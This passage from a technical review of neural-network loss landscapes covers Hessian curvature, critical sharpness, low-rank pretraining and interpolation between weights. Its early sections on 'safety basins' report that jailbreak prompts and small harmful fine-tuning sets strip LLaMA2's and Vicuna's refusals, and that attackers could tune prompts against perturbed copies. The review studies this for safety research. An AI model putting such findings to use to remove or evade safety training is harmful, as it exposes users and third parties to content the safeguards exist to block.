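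Part of the high plateau comes from the scoring. At α = 0.5 and −0.5, LLaMA2 produced strings of unrelated words, which count as successful attacks because they contain no refusal. The opposite error sometimes occurred with the LLaMA2 base model, which appeared to refuse when it repeated safety instructions from its prompt.

Nonsense is only part of the explanation. At α = −0.25, LLaMA2 correctly solved a word problem about a company's spending and began a tutorial on creating viruses. At α = 0.25, it still refused to write the tutorial but failed to solve the word problem. The model can lose its refusals before its general ability, or the reverse, depending on which way its weights move along the line.

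To check that the unsafe models were still fluent, Peng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy. It stayed low between about α = −0.4 and α = 0.4, but not outside that range. But a perplexity plot can hide a large rise near its centre. If the cross-entropy rises from 2 to 3 and then 10, the perplexity rises from 7 to 20 and then 22,000, and the first rise is invisible on a linear axis that reaches 22,000.

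Peng and colleagues also plotted LLaMA2's scores on multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra, American history and American foreign policy along one random direction. These scores declined gradually, and two of them peaked slightly away from the centre. They concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Margins could also explain the contrast. A model trained to refuse may do so with a large margin on nearly every harmful request, while its margins on exam questions are probably smaller and more varied.

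The curve's shape depends as much on the requests as on the score. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and four out of six that other researchers had designed for LLaMA2 worked on the original weights. Fewer worked on some of the slightly shifted copies of the model. The original weights were therefore close to a peak of vulnerability for these prompts, although they were in the middle of a basin for ordinary harmful requests. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could probably remove this difference by tuning a prompt against several shifted copies at once.

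Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) also reshaped the curve, so a basin's depth depends on both the weights and the prompt. Peng and colleagues summarise each curve by the average share of requests on which the attack fails between α = −0.5 and 0.5. For an early version of Mistral, this average was 74% with the default prompt and 21% with none.

### Basins for other abilities

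Chen and colleagues tested basic capabilities, maths, coding and safety, and found that ordinary abilities have basins too. They describe pre-training as creating a broad basin for basic capabilities, and later training as creating smaller basins inside it for specific skills. This contradicts the claim that the shape is unique to safety. The two groups used different models, tests and direction scalings, and it isn't clear which of these differences best explains the disagreement.

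A single basin width for the whole model hides differences between abilities. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stays stable only up to a third of the noise level that Chen and colleagues give as the basin's size.

The basin also grows with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, Chen and colleagues found that it widens from 0.5 billion parameters to 32 billion. Measuring noise per weight doesn't explain this growth, which would look even greater in Euclidean distance because the same noise moves the largest model about eight times as far as the smallest.

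Larger margins could explain much of the growth. A bigger model usually gives more probability to the right answer on a given test, so it takes more noise to change its decisions. The basin would then measure confidence on that test as well as the loss surface. Training length also matters, since very long pre-training can make a model more sensitive to noise.

### Is the basin more than a threshold effect?

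Chen and colleagues find flat floors with sudden edges when they plot right-or-wrong scores, but smooth curves when they plot the likelihood that the same models assign to text. A threshold on a gradually changing quantity would produce this difference.

They reply that the basin reflects "semantic stability": the noisy model keeps giving answers with the same meaning, so the flat score isn't just an accident of the cut-off between right and wrong. This would be a real and useful property of the model, but the only evidence for it is thin, consisting of the answers to one prompt at noise of 0.01, more than three times the stated size of the basin. At that level the model's coding score is already zero. The example shows that a model can still answer one prompt consistently after it has lost the ability to code, but it has little bearing on what happens inside the basin.

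The threshold account also predicts stable answers. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the text stays exactly the same until another token overtakes the first choice, and the probabilities can drift a long way before that happens. Measuring the KL divergence between the original and noisy models at several noise levels inside the basin could separate the two accounts. The divergence would quadruple each time the noise doubles if the basin is a parabola, but would stay near zero up to the edge if the floor is flat. Scherlis and Belrose found roughly parabolic behaviour in Pythia 31M, but that model is far smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, so the question is still open for large models.

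The basin still matters. Someone who compresses a model's weights mainly needs to know whether the model will still give the right answers, and an accuracy curve measures that directly. But flat accuracy across the basin does not imply that the loss is flat there too.

### What min-max scaling hides

Chen and colleagues also rescale each curve so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

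scaled value = (f − minimum)/(maximum − minimum).

This scaling puts different benchmarks on one plot, but it hides how far each score fell. Suppose a small model falls from 30% to 25% on a test with four options, while a large one falls from 80% to 25%. Both scaled curves run from 1 to 0, though the small model started only 5 points above chance and the large one started 55 points above it. Scaling also magnifies the noise in the small model's curve. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 1.4 points, which is more than a quarter of that 5-point range.

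The plotted range also changes the shape of a curve scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the loss 2 + α², the point at α = 1 is at the top of a plot that runs from α = 0 to α = 1, but at a height of only 0.01 on one that extends to α = 10, where the curve around it looks flat. This matters most for cross-entropy, because its maximum can keep rising as the range widens. Unless the original minimum and maximum are given beside each scaled curve, readers can't tell a collapse from a small dip.

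### Worst-case and fine-tuning directions

All the basins so far were measured along random directions. Along the worst-case direction that Chen and colleagues search for, the flat region almost disappears and the model's abilities collapse nearly at once. The search may miss the true worst case, so the flat region could be even narrower than they found.

The curves along fine-tuning directions fall between the random and worst-case ones, so ordinary fine-tuning does more damage per unit of distance than random noise, but far less than an optimised attack. Fine-tuning on harmful data, however, was found to move the model almost along the worst-case direction, which explains how it can destroy a skill so quickly.

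We would expect this ordering if the surface has a few very sharp directions. In the earlier worked example, a random move had to be 224 times as long as a move along the sharpest direction to raise the loss by the same amount. Fine-tuning follows gradients, which tend to have much larger components along sharp directions than random vectors do.

### Does a wide basin protect safety training?

A wide basin along random directions shows that a model's refusals will survive random disturbances of that size, such as rounding errors from storing the weights at lower precision. Rounding errors aren't perfectly random, though, so this needs a test too. The basin is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because a fine-tuning update isn't a random direction. *AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin as the region where a model's safety score stays within a threshold, up to a maximum distance along two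 random directions, so its definition doesn't cover fine-tuning updates.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 and Vicuna on small sets of harmful examples and tested them on 520 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, both models had refused nearly all of these requests.

| Harmful training examples | LLaMA2, attacks that succeed | Vicuna, attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
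| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

LLaMA2 had the better average safety across its random slices, and Peng and colleagues take its slightly lower rates as evidence that such averages predict the risk from fine-tuning. But the comparison covers only two models, and fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to break the safety of both.

Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones left the models about as safe as before. Peng and colleagues describe the mixed training as keeping the model inside the basin. But on a plot through the fine-tuned model, being inside the basin means almost the same thing as still being safe, so this description doesn't show that the basin's width along random directions protected the model.

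Staying close to the original weights can't provide the protection by itself either. In the Alpaca run that Chen and colleagues measured, fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-7B by only 3.14, about an eightieth of the basin's radius of 250. If the model's sharpest direction were as extreme as the one in the worked example, moving 3.14 along it would do as much damage as moving about 700 in a random direction. Harmful fine-tuning could then take the model out of the safe region while barely changing its weights.

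Chen and colleagues also prove that the size of the basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, even adversarial fine-tuning. Such a guarantee is possible because noise blurs the difference between two nearby models. The usual argument, known as randomised smoothing, compares a cloud of noisy copies around the original weights with another cloud around the fine-tuned weights. If a share q of the first cloud passes a test, the share of the second cloud that passes is at least

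Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − |δ|/σ),

where δ is the change in the weights, σ is the noise per weight and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The relevant scale is σ, which is 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B, rather than the basin's radius of 250. Even if 99.995% of the noisy copies passed, the formula would guarantee a pass rate of one half only for changes of up to about 0.012. The Alpaca run moved the model about 270 times as far. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy copies, and the fine-tuned model itself could do worse. A basin would have to be hundreds of times wider before the guarantee could cover a model's refusals through even a short fine-tuning run.

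## What do curves along chosen directions add?

Random slices average over the whole Hessian, so they nearly always miss the few directions along which the loss rises fastest or still falls. Finding those directions takes extra work, but plotting the loss along them can give information that no feasible number of random slices would, such as whether the next training step will raise the loss. The new risk is that two slices may differ because of their directions rather than the loss surfaces, since a chosen direction depends on the weights, the data or the optimiser.

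### Finding the extreme eigenvectors

Power iteration is the simplest method. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the vector gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.

In a trained image classifier, the eigenvalue largest in magnitude is usually the top one, λ₁. To find the most negative eigenvalue, Böttcher and Wheeler run a second search with Hv − λ₁v in place of Hv. This keeps the eigenvectors the same but lowers every eigenvalue by λ₁, so the most negative one now has the largest magnitude. Adding λ₁ back gives its original value.

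Power iteration would be slow at this second search. In ResNet-56, the shift moves the lowest eigenvalue from −16.4 to −5,024.3 and the many near zero to about −5,007.9, so they differ by only 0.3%. From a random start, power iteration would take at least 2,800 Hessian-vector products to make the wanted eigenvector outweigh those whose eigenvalues were near zero by ten to one. Böttcher and Wheeler instead use a version of the Lanczos method, which combines all the products so far into the best available estimate. If the other eigenvalues aren't close to the lowest one, this would take about 90 products by a standard convergence estimate.

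### Descent that random slices miss

Böttcher and Wheeler plotted five classifiers of CIFAR-10 images in two ways: along random directions, and along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The table gives the lowest training loss they found in each plot. The last column compares test accuracy at the trained network with accuracy at the lowest point of the eigenvector plot. (Skip connections let signals bypass layers.)

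| Network | Extreme eigenvalues | Training loss | Lowest, random plot | Lowest, eigenvector plot | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | −16.4 and 5,008 | 0.000920 | 0.000910 | 0.000875 | 93.66%, 93.66% |
| DenseNet-121 | −109 and 1,938 | 0.000807 | 0.000803 | 0.000061 | 95.63%, 95.32% |
| ResNet-56, no skip connections | −39,309 and 50,064,044 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.135 | 86.69%, 86.74% |
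| MobileNetV2 | −405 and 1,061,115 | 0.0493 | 0.0492 | 0.0490 | 93.91%, 93.93% |
| GoogLeNet | −8,209 and 1,427,483 | 0.0395 | 0.0391 | 0.0391 | 92.82%, 92.76% |

All five networks have directions of negative curvature, but following one lowered the training loss substantially only in DenseNet-121. Its training loss fell 13-fold, while its test loss rose from 0.169 to 0.246. The plot along random directions did not show this descent. Accuracy barely changed, so the network may mostly have become more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

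Heavily tuned image classifiers may be a poor test of whether such descents are useful. Böttcher and Wheeler also trained two plain networks, with 2 and 10 layers, to fit a smooth function of one variable from 50 points. For the 2-layer network, the point with the lowest training loss in the eigenvector plot had 9% lower training loss and 1% lower test loss than its counterpart in the random plot. For the 10-layer network, the differences were 26% and 6%. Following negative curvature can therefore lead to a better model, though further ordinary training might have found the same improvement.

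The eigenvalue alone is a poor predictor of how far the loss will fall. DenseNet-121 reached its lowest loss at a distance of 0.2 along the downward eigenvector, although a parabola with the same curvature would have reached zero loss by 0.004. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, likewise found that the quadratic approximation was far off along directions of negative curvature, though it was close to the true loss along directions of positive curvature. They also found that the best learning rate along a direction of positive curvature was roughly 1 divided by the curvature, as it would be on a parabola, but that this rule failed where the curvature was negative. A downward parabola has no lowest point, so one has to compute the loss along the slice to find where the descent ends.

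Downward directions are easier to see early in training. Li, Li and Zhan plotted slices along the eigenvectors with the five most positive and five most negative eigenvalues after 10, 50 and 200 passes over the data. The slices for positive eigenvalues almost always showed a plain valley. In the slices for negative eigenvalues, two simpler networks sat at the top of a small hump in the loss, which shrank as training went on. A MobileNetV2 fine-tuned on bird photographs showed no obvious hump.

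A two-variable loss shows why negative curvature can fade in this way. Let L(x, y) = ½x²(1 + cos y). At y = 0 the loss is x² and the curvature along y is −½x², so the negative curvature is always half the size of the loss and disappears when x reaches zero. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) uses a related argument to predict that a network's negative eigenvalues are proportional to its training loss on average, and reports a linear relationship between the loss and the sum of those eigenvalues. On this account, a trained network has negative eigenvalues because it is close to a minimum but has not reached it.

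Eigenvector slices don't remove the effect of weight scale. Böttcher and Wheeler leave the eigenvectors unscaled because the Hessian already reflects how the network stores its parameters. Leaving them unscaled is right for studying step sizes, but the lopsided two-weight network from earlier still has a top eigenvalue of 100.01, compared with 2 for its balanced copy, even though both compute the same function.

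### The optimiser's next step

Training depends on the loss along the direction of the optimiser's next step. With update direction Δ and learning rate η, that step moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηΔ. Kalra and colleagues define the critical learning rate η_c as the smallest η at which the step would raise the loss, and the critical sharpness as 2/η_c.

The factor of 2 comes from the quadratic approximation,

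L(θ − ηΔ) ≈ L(θ) − η(Δ·g) + ½η²(ΔᵀHΔ),

where g is the gradient. For small η the linear term lowers the loss. The two terms cancel when η = 2(Δ·g)/(ΔᵀHΔ), which is 2 divided by the directional sharpness,

λ_dir = ΔᵀHΔ/(Δ·g).

On a parabola, critical and directional sharpness are therefore equal. For plain gradient descent Δ = g. Writing g in terms of the Hessian's unit eigenvectors, with components cᵢ = g·uᵢ, gives

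λ_dir = (c₁²λ₁ + … + cₙ²λₙ)/(c₁² + … + cₙ²).

The curvature along the gradient, like that of any slice, is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It can't exceed the top eigenvalue, and equals it only if the gradient lies entirely in the sharpest direction. The gradient gives more weight to sharp directions than a random direction does, because on a quadratic surface its component along each eigenvector is the eigenvalue times the distance from the minimum along that eigenvector.

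A slice along the gradient can have a much higher curvature than a random slice. In the million-parameter example with ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest at 0.001, a random slice had a curvature of about 0.002. At a point equally far from the minimum along every eigenvector, the slice along the gradient has a curvature of 99.999. If training had already cut the distance along each of the ten sharp directions to a thousandth of the distance along each of the others, the curvature along the gradient would still be about 9.

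The loss 5x² + 0.5y² from the first section shows how the search by doubling and bisection finds η_c. At the point (1, 1) the loss is 5.5, the gradient is (10, 1) and λ_dir is 1,001/101 = 9.91, so the true critical learning rate is 0.2018.

1. Start from a guess, such as 0.15. The loss there is below 5.5, so double the step to 0.3, where the loss is above 5.5. The answer lies between these two values.
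2. Test the midpoint, 0.225. The loss is too high, so this becomes the new upper bound.
3. Repeat at 0.1875 (lower), 0.20625 (higher) and 0.196875 (lower).
4. Stop, because the two bounds now differ by less than a sixteenth, and take their midpoint, 0.2016.

The search takes six loss evaluations and gives a critical sharpness of 9.92. During training, Kalra and colleagues start each search from the previous answer, so one or two doublings or halvings are usually enough, and four bisections always narrow the interval enough. But if the loss rises above its starting value and then dips below it again, the doubling can skip over the rise, and the search then returns a later crossing.

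When the loss along the direction is not a parabola, critical sharpness reflects the curvature all the way from θ to the crossing point, much as a three-point estimate does. If the curvature decreases along the way, critical sharpness is lower than directional sharpness.

Many optimisation programs already make a coarser version of this measurement. In Armijo backtracking, the program tries a step and halves it until the loss falls by at least a small fraction of what the slope predicts. On a parabola with curvature q along the gradient, q lies between about 1/α and 2/α, where α is the accepted step. *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (Ashmitha R and Frochte, 2026) compared this step with the top eigenvalue in three image classifiers. Each measurement of the step took about five forward passes. The logarithms of the two quantities had a correlation of −0.91 to −0.95. Removing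 each run's trend weakened it to between −0.60 and −0.70, so much of the correlation comes from their long-term trends over training. The step is a reasonable guide to whether the surface is becoming sharper, but a rougher guide to short-term changes.

Slices along the gradient also miss saddles. In *On the Convex Behavior of Deep Neural Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2020) observed that the curvature along the gradient was rarely negative during training, even though the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. They split the Hessian into a part with no negative eigenvalues and a remainder, and showed that in large networks with standard initialisation the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the remainder.

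### Curvature during language-model training

Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. If P is the diagonal matrix of those divisors, the update without momentum is P⁻¹g. In the rescaled coordinates P^(1/2)θ, this update is plain gradient descent and the Hessian is P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), so λ_dir becomes an average of that matrix's eigenvalues.

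The limit for gradient descent then applies to the rescaled Hessian, and λ_dir can exceed the top eigenvalue of H. In the example above, dividing every gradient by 0.1 makes each step ten times as long and raises the directional sharpness to 99, although the top eigenvalue of H is still 10. The result is approximate for Adam because Adam also uses momentum.

Kalra and colleagues first checked their measure on small networks trained on CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 0.03, the edge of stability is at 2/0.03 ≈ 67. When each training step used the whole training set, the top eigenvalue rose gradually towards this value, while critical sharpness stayed nearly level and then jumped to it, presumably because the gradient had little component along the sharpest direction until the parameters began to oscillate there. Critical sharpness was therefore of little use for detecting that the edge was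 near, though with smaller batches both measures rose from the start.

In a GPT-style model with about 100 million parameters, critical sharpness followed the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian throughout training. Both fell during learning-rate warmup, levelled off, and rose again when the learning rate decreased.

They then measured critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The model trained on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called mid-training, on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mix. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at first and then increased through the rest of both stages. Small networks were known to show this steady increase, called progressive sharpening, but nobody had shown it at this scale.

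The trend is more reliable than the values, because Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones and didn't have Adam's saved running averages. They rebuilt the averages over 100 batches without changing the weights, then averaged the critical learning rate over the next 100. The increase doesn't show that the model would have sharpened by itself, because the learning rate was falling for nearly the whole run, and a lower learning rate allows sharper regions.

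### One loss along another loss's direction

Fine-tuning a model on new data can damage what it already knows. To measure this risk, Kalra and colleagues take the update direction from one loss, L₂, and find the smallest step along it that raises another loss, L₁. Dividing 2 by that step gives the relative critical sharpness. On a parabola it equals

ΔᵀH₁Δ/(Δ·g₁),

where g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of L₁.

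Relative critical sharpness depends on the update's alignment with the old loss's gradient as well as on curvature. If the new update becomes less aligned with that gradient and Δ·g₁ falls to a tenth of its value, the measure rises tenfold even if the curvature is unchanged. If the two directions are perpendicular and the surface bends upward, any step raises L₁ and the measure is infinite. A high value means that a small step along the update is enough to harm the old task, but it doesn't show whether curvature or poor alignment is the cause.

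For OLMo-2 7B, L₂ was the loss on a mixture of the original web text and mathematical text. When the mixture was mostly maths, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the web text than for the other tasks. Adding web text lowered it, but above about 70% web text, the maths and question-answering tasks became more sensitive than the web text. The mixture at that crossover allowed the largest step before performance on any task got worse.

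To test this prediction, they trained the model on a billion tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, the school maths problems, were usually highest with little web text and a learning rate above the critical value for the web text. Those settings lowered scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. MMLU scores stayed highest when the learning rate was below the critical value. The best compromise was about 60% web text with a learning rate of 0.00003.

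So whether leaving the pre-trained basin is harmful depends on the task. The agreement between 60% and 70% is encouraging, but it comes from one starting model and one main pair of data sources. The critical learning rate also describes a single step, while the training runs took 16,000. A step safe by itself could still do damage when repeated, and an early rise in the old loss could reverse later. For the full mid-training mix, the same analysis suggested 60% web text, whereas OLMo's developers used 47%, but Kalra and colleagues didn't train models to check this.

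### Comparing pre-training methods

Shivagunde and colleagues used both random and singular-vector slices to compare ordinary, full-rank pre-training with five low-rank methods. A low-rank matrix can be stored as the product of two narrow matrices, which take much less memory. The team used each method to train Llama-style models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. Lower perplexity in the table is better.

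| Method | Where it saves memory | Perplexity at 350 million | Sharpness, 100 random directions | Sharpness, strongest singular direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | nowhere | 19.43 | high | low to moderate |
| GaLore | low-rank gradient updates | 19.87 | fairly low | moderate to high |
| Fira | low-rank optimiser memory, full-rank updates | 17.40 | low | lowest |
| CoLA | two narrow matrices with a nonlinear step between them | 19.58 | high | high |
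| SLTrain | low-rank plus sparse matrices | 20.64 | low to moderate | low to moderate |
| ReLoRA | low-rank additions, merged into the weights at intervals | 29.99 | by far the highest | high |

Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that full-rank training ends in a sharper basin than the low-rank methods along random directions and a flatter one along the strongest singular direction. GaLore fits this pattern well, but ReLoRA and Fira don't. ReLoRA's sharpness score along random directions was 10 to 100 times higher than the other methods' at every model size. They call Fira the flattest method along the strongest singular direction, but they also write that full-rank training was flatter at the two larger sizes.

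Fira's largest singular values peaked at about 30 in the 130-million-parameter model and 40 in the 350-million-parameter one, compared with 4 to 7 for full-rank training and about 3 for GaLore. Because the direction includes the singular value, the same α moves Fira's weights much farther than GaLore's. The loss still rose less for Fira than for GaLore, which had a sharpness of 0.005 to 0.007.

Because the random directions are unscaled, differences in weight size could explain part of the contrast between full-rank and low-rank training. The singular-vector slices are less affected by this problem, so their results are more secure. Multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by it rescales the singular directions in the same proportion, so the slice doesn't change. Rotating the queries and keys of an attention head also leaves the slice unchanged. Repeating the random slices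 with each direction scaled to the layer's weights would be a useful check, and Shivagunde and colleagues agree that the right scaling is an open question.

They also interpret the variance between random slices as a sign of how unevenly the loss rises in different directions. At 60 million parameters, the variance was around 10⁻⁵ for full-rank training and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for the low-rank methods other than ReLoRA, but the gap had closed by 350 million parameters. However, variance also grows with overall sharpness. If every eigenvalue were ten times larger, the variance would be a hundred times larger, even though the surface would be no more uneven. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean rise would remove this effect.

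Shivagunde and colleagues measured barriers on slices between models, defining a barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends. As training went on, barriers shrank between successive checkpoints of one run but grew between models trained with different methods, where they ranged from about 2 to 8. A rise of 2 in cross-entropy multiplies perplexity by more than seven. They conclude that each method reaches its own basin. But they trained only one model per method and size, so they couldn't compare two runs of the same method. Two full-rank runs from different random starts might have just as high a barrier between them.

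Finally, they tested whether such measures help predict scores on 11 language tasks. They predicted the average score for each of 90 checkpoints with a linear formula, fitted by leaving out one model size or training method at a time.

| Information used | Correlation, new model size | Correlation, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight other measures | 0.498 | 0.431 |
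| Both | 0.913 | 0.895 |

Seven of the eight measures describe activations or the singular values of the weights and updates, and the eighth is the barrier between successive checkpoints. Shivagunde and colleagues chose them because their correlations with the task scores had the same sign at all three sizes. Slice sharpness was not among the eight, so its correlation either changed sign between sizes or was weaker than those of the measures they kept. The result is no evidence that a flatter slice predicts better task scores. They also chose the measures on the same checkpoints they used for the test, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new models.

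### When the two sides of a valley differ

Nearly all the measures so far treat the two sides of a slice alike. *Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) showed that the sides can be very different. It calls a unit direction asymmetric if, over some range of distances from the network, the loss rises with a slope below p on one side and above c × p on the other, with c greater than 1. In ResNet-110, an image classifier, one direction had a slope below 0.2 on the flat side and above 1.5 on the steep side, between distances of 1.2 and 2.5.

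They found such directions in all the networks they tested by drawing each entry between 0 and 1, whereas entries between −1 and 1 usually gave a symmetric slice. Li, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks*, traced the difference to the signs of the entries. They took seven kinds of random direction that gave nearly symmetric slices through VGG16, an image classifier with batch normalisation, and changed the sign of each entry to match that of the corresponding weight. All seven slices became strongly asymmetric, with the flat side in the direction that increased the weights' magnitudes. When they matched only some of the signs, the asymmetry increased with the share they matched.

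Moving along a sign-matched direction makes every weight larger in absolute value, which roughly preserves the patterns the network has learned. Moving the other way shrinks the weights and reverses the signs of the smallest. In the simplest case, the direction is θ itself, and a three-layer ReLU network without biases has all its scores multiplied by (1 + α)³. An example with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.127 at α = 0, 0.001 at α = 0.5 and 0.576 at α = −0.5, though the prediction is the same at all three points. This part of the asymmetry comes from changes in confidence, and for a misclassified example the loss would be steeper on the other side. But confidence doesn't explain all of the asymmetry, because Li, Tang and colleagues also found asymmetric error rates, both in VGG16 and in a classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

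The effect is hard to see along Gaussian directions because the signs of their entries match those of the weights about half the time. With a million weights, the share of matches has a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points. All-positive directions also match about half of the ordinary weights, but they match nearly all the scales in batch-normalisation layers, which normally start at 1 and stay positive. When Li, Tang and colleagues started these scales at random values around zero, the asymmetry along all-positive directions almost disappeared.

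He and colleagues argue that moving from the training minimum toward the flat side lowers the expected test loss. Suppose the training loss rises with a slope of 7 to the left of its minimum and 1 to the right, and the test loss is the same curve shifted by 0.4 in either direction with equal probability. At the training minimum, the test loss is on average (2.8 + 0.4)/2 = 1.6 above its lowest value. At a point 0.4 to the right, it is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 above. In one slice through ResNet-110, shifting the test curve by 0.4 made it closely match the training curve. He and colleagues assume that the shift is equally likely in both directions, which is doubtful along a direction that changes confidence, since a rise in confidence tends to increase the loss more on test data than on training data.

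Averaging both sides of a slice into one sharpness score hides any asymmetry, which can be measured by half the difference between f(α) and f(−α). The evidence on signs comes only from image classifiers. Li, Tang and colleagues expect the effect mainly in networks that combine ReLUs with the softmax used in cross-entropy loss. Many language models use other activation functions, so the effect needs to be tested separately in them.

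Signs also affect the loss along the line between two networks. If the weights of networks A and B were independent, normally distributed and equal in size, the direction from A to B would match the signs of B's weights 75% of the time, and the opposite direction would match A's equally often. Each network's steep side would then tend to face the other network. If B's weights were twice as large, the matches would be 85% for B and 65% for A, so B's valley should look more asymmetric. Li, Tang and colleagues found this pattern between networks trained with batches of 32 and 2,048. The large-batch network had larger weights and a flatter, clearly asymmetric valley, while the small-batch network's valley was sharper and nearly symmetric.

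## Does a smooth straight line from start to finish show that training was easy?

The loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained ones is weak evidence of how easy training was, whether the loss falls steadily or has bumps and plateaus. Training takes a different route, and researchers have lengthened plateaus and produced bumps in networks that still trained successfully.

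### The original argument

Goodfellow and colleagues computed the loss along such a line for seven models. Most were models of MNIST digits, and the others were a convolutional classifier of CIFAR-10 images and a recurrent language model. The models were strong for 2014, and the best digit classifier misclassified only about 78 of 10,000 test images.

In most cases the loss flattened briefly near the start and then fell smoothly to the end. The convolutional network had a wide, low barrier close to its initial weights, possibly because those weights were too large. A generative model of digits had a second minimum with high error partway along the line, but training had passed well around it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such tasks are "relatively easy to optimize". Their argument has three steps:

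1. Along the line from start to solution, the loss falls without meeting a significant barrier.
2. So training had no serious obstacles to get past.
3. So the task was easy to optimise.

The move from step 1 to step 2 needs the most support. The line is one of very many routes, and nobody can draw it until training has found the solution. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that finding a good direction in a high-dimensional space is hard, but thought it much easier than getting around obstacles in many directions at once. They also warned that they had studied only models that performed well, perhaps because people had tuned them until training worked.

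A loss surface can be far from convex and still have a smooth line through it. The argument that a smooth line shows easy training is appealing partly because of how convex losses behave. If a loss is convex, it falls all the way along any straight line to the minimum and falls fastest at the start, so there can't be a bump or a long plateau before a late drop. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) notes that people have therefore used a monotonic line as a rough sign of a well-behaved loss surface.

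In the two-weight network from earlier, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the loss falls smoothly along the line from (0, 0) to the solution (1, 1). It equals ½(1 − α²)² on that line, so it drops from 0.5 to 0.28 at the halfway point and then to 0. But the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent started there would never move. Real networks start from small random weights near such a saddle rather than exactly on it, and Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the flat stretch at the beginning of their curves to the saddle.

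Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 either, because training can be slow without any obstacles. In the earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 100 and all the others at 0.001, the loss along every straight line to the minimum is a parabola. The learning rate for gradient descent must stay below 0.02, and even at that limit each step shortens the distance along the flat directions by only 0.002%, so halving it takes about 35,000 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that this kind of poor conditioning, together with noisy gradients, was the main difficulty in training.

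### The route that training takes

The training path meets the line at both ends but leaves it in between. In a digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues studied, the part of the parameter vector along the line made up at least two thirds of the vector's length throughout training, so the part off the line was not negligible.

Even a random walk in a high-dimensional space strays far from the straight line between its start and end, so a large distance from the line doesn't show that an obstacle pushed training away. The first and second halves of a long random walk are nearly perpendicular moves of about equal length. The start, midpoint and end therefore form a right-angled triangle, with the midpoint about half the line's length away from the line. Goodfellow and colleagues ran random walks as a control and found that plots of distance from the line had much the same shape for all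 of them.

To look for obstacles, they computed the loss between points on the training path and the nearest points on the line. They found none in most models. In the digit classifier trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes), the loss was smooth along the line, but a low, very steep ridge confined training to a narrow canyon and kept it from reaching the line.

### Plateaus in larger networks

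In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment on newer image classifiers. He measured the test loss at 100 evenly spaced points along each line, with three training runs per network. He also drew lines to the final weights from checkpoints saved during training. In the table, a barrier is any rise above the loss at the line's starting point.

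| Network and data | Line from the initial weights | First checkpoint with a barrier | Barrier gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | smooth, roughly convex fall | none | – |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | near its initial value for most of the line | about update 16 of 62,560 | update 8,000 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | the same, with a slight rise | about update 16 of 62,560 | update 2,000 |
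| ResNet-50, ImageNet | no fall before the last point | about update 256 of 112,590 | update 50,000 |

The smooth curve from 2014 thus reappeared only on MNIST. In the other networks, the error also stayed at the level of random guessing until near the end of the line, so an optimiser following the line would have had almost nothing to guide it. All four networks still reached their standard accuracy.

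Frankle offers two explanations for the barriers that appear after a few updates. Poor early updates may make optimisation unnecessarily difficult, or the line from the initial weights may be uninformative because the untrained network is so bad that almost any move toward the solution improves it. The second explanation fits the way he measures a barrier. If a line crosses a region where the loss is 2.3, there is no barrier for a network that starts at 2.3, but there is a barrier of 0.5 for one that has already reached 1.8.

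Batch normalisation may also have lengthened the plateaus. Frankle doesn't specify how he handled the running averages in the ResNets. If he interpolated them along with the weights, and the running variance of some signal fell from its usual starting value of 1 to 0.01 during training, the interpolated variance at α = 0.99 would be 0.0199. That is about twice the trained value, so the layer would shrink the signal by a factor of about 1.4. Such errors could compound over 50 layers and ruin the output of a network whose weights were almost fully trained.

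### When the loss falls all the way

Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, measured monotonicity instead of judging it by eye. Their measure is the largest rise in training loss from any point on the line to any later point, and the line is monotonic if this is zero. They recomputed the batch-normalisation averages at each of 50 steps, which removes the problem just described.

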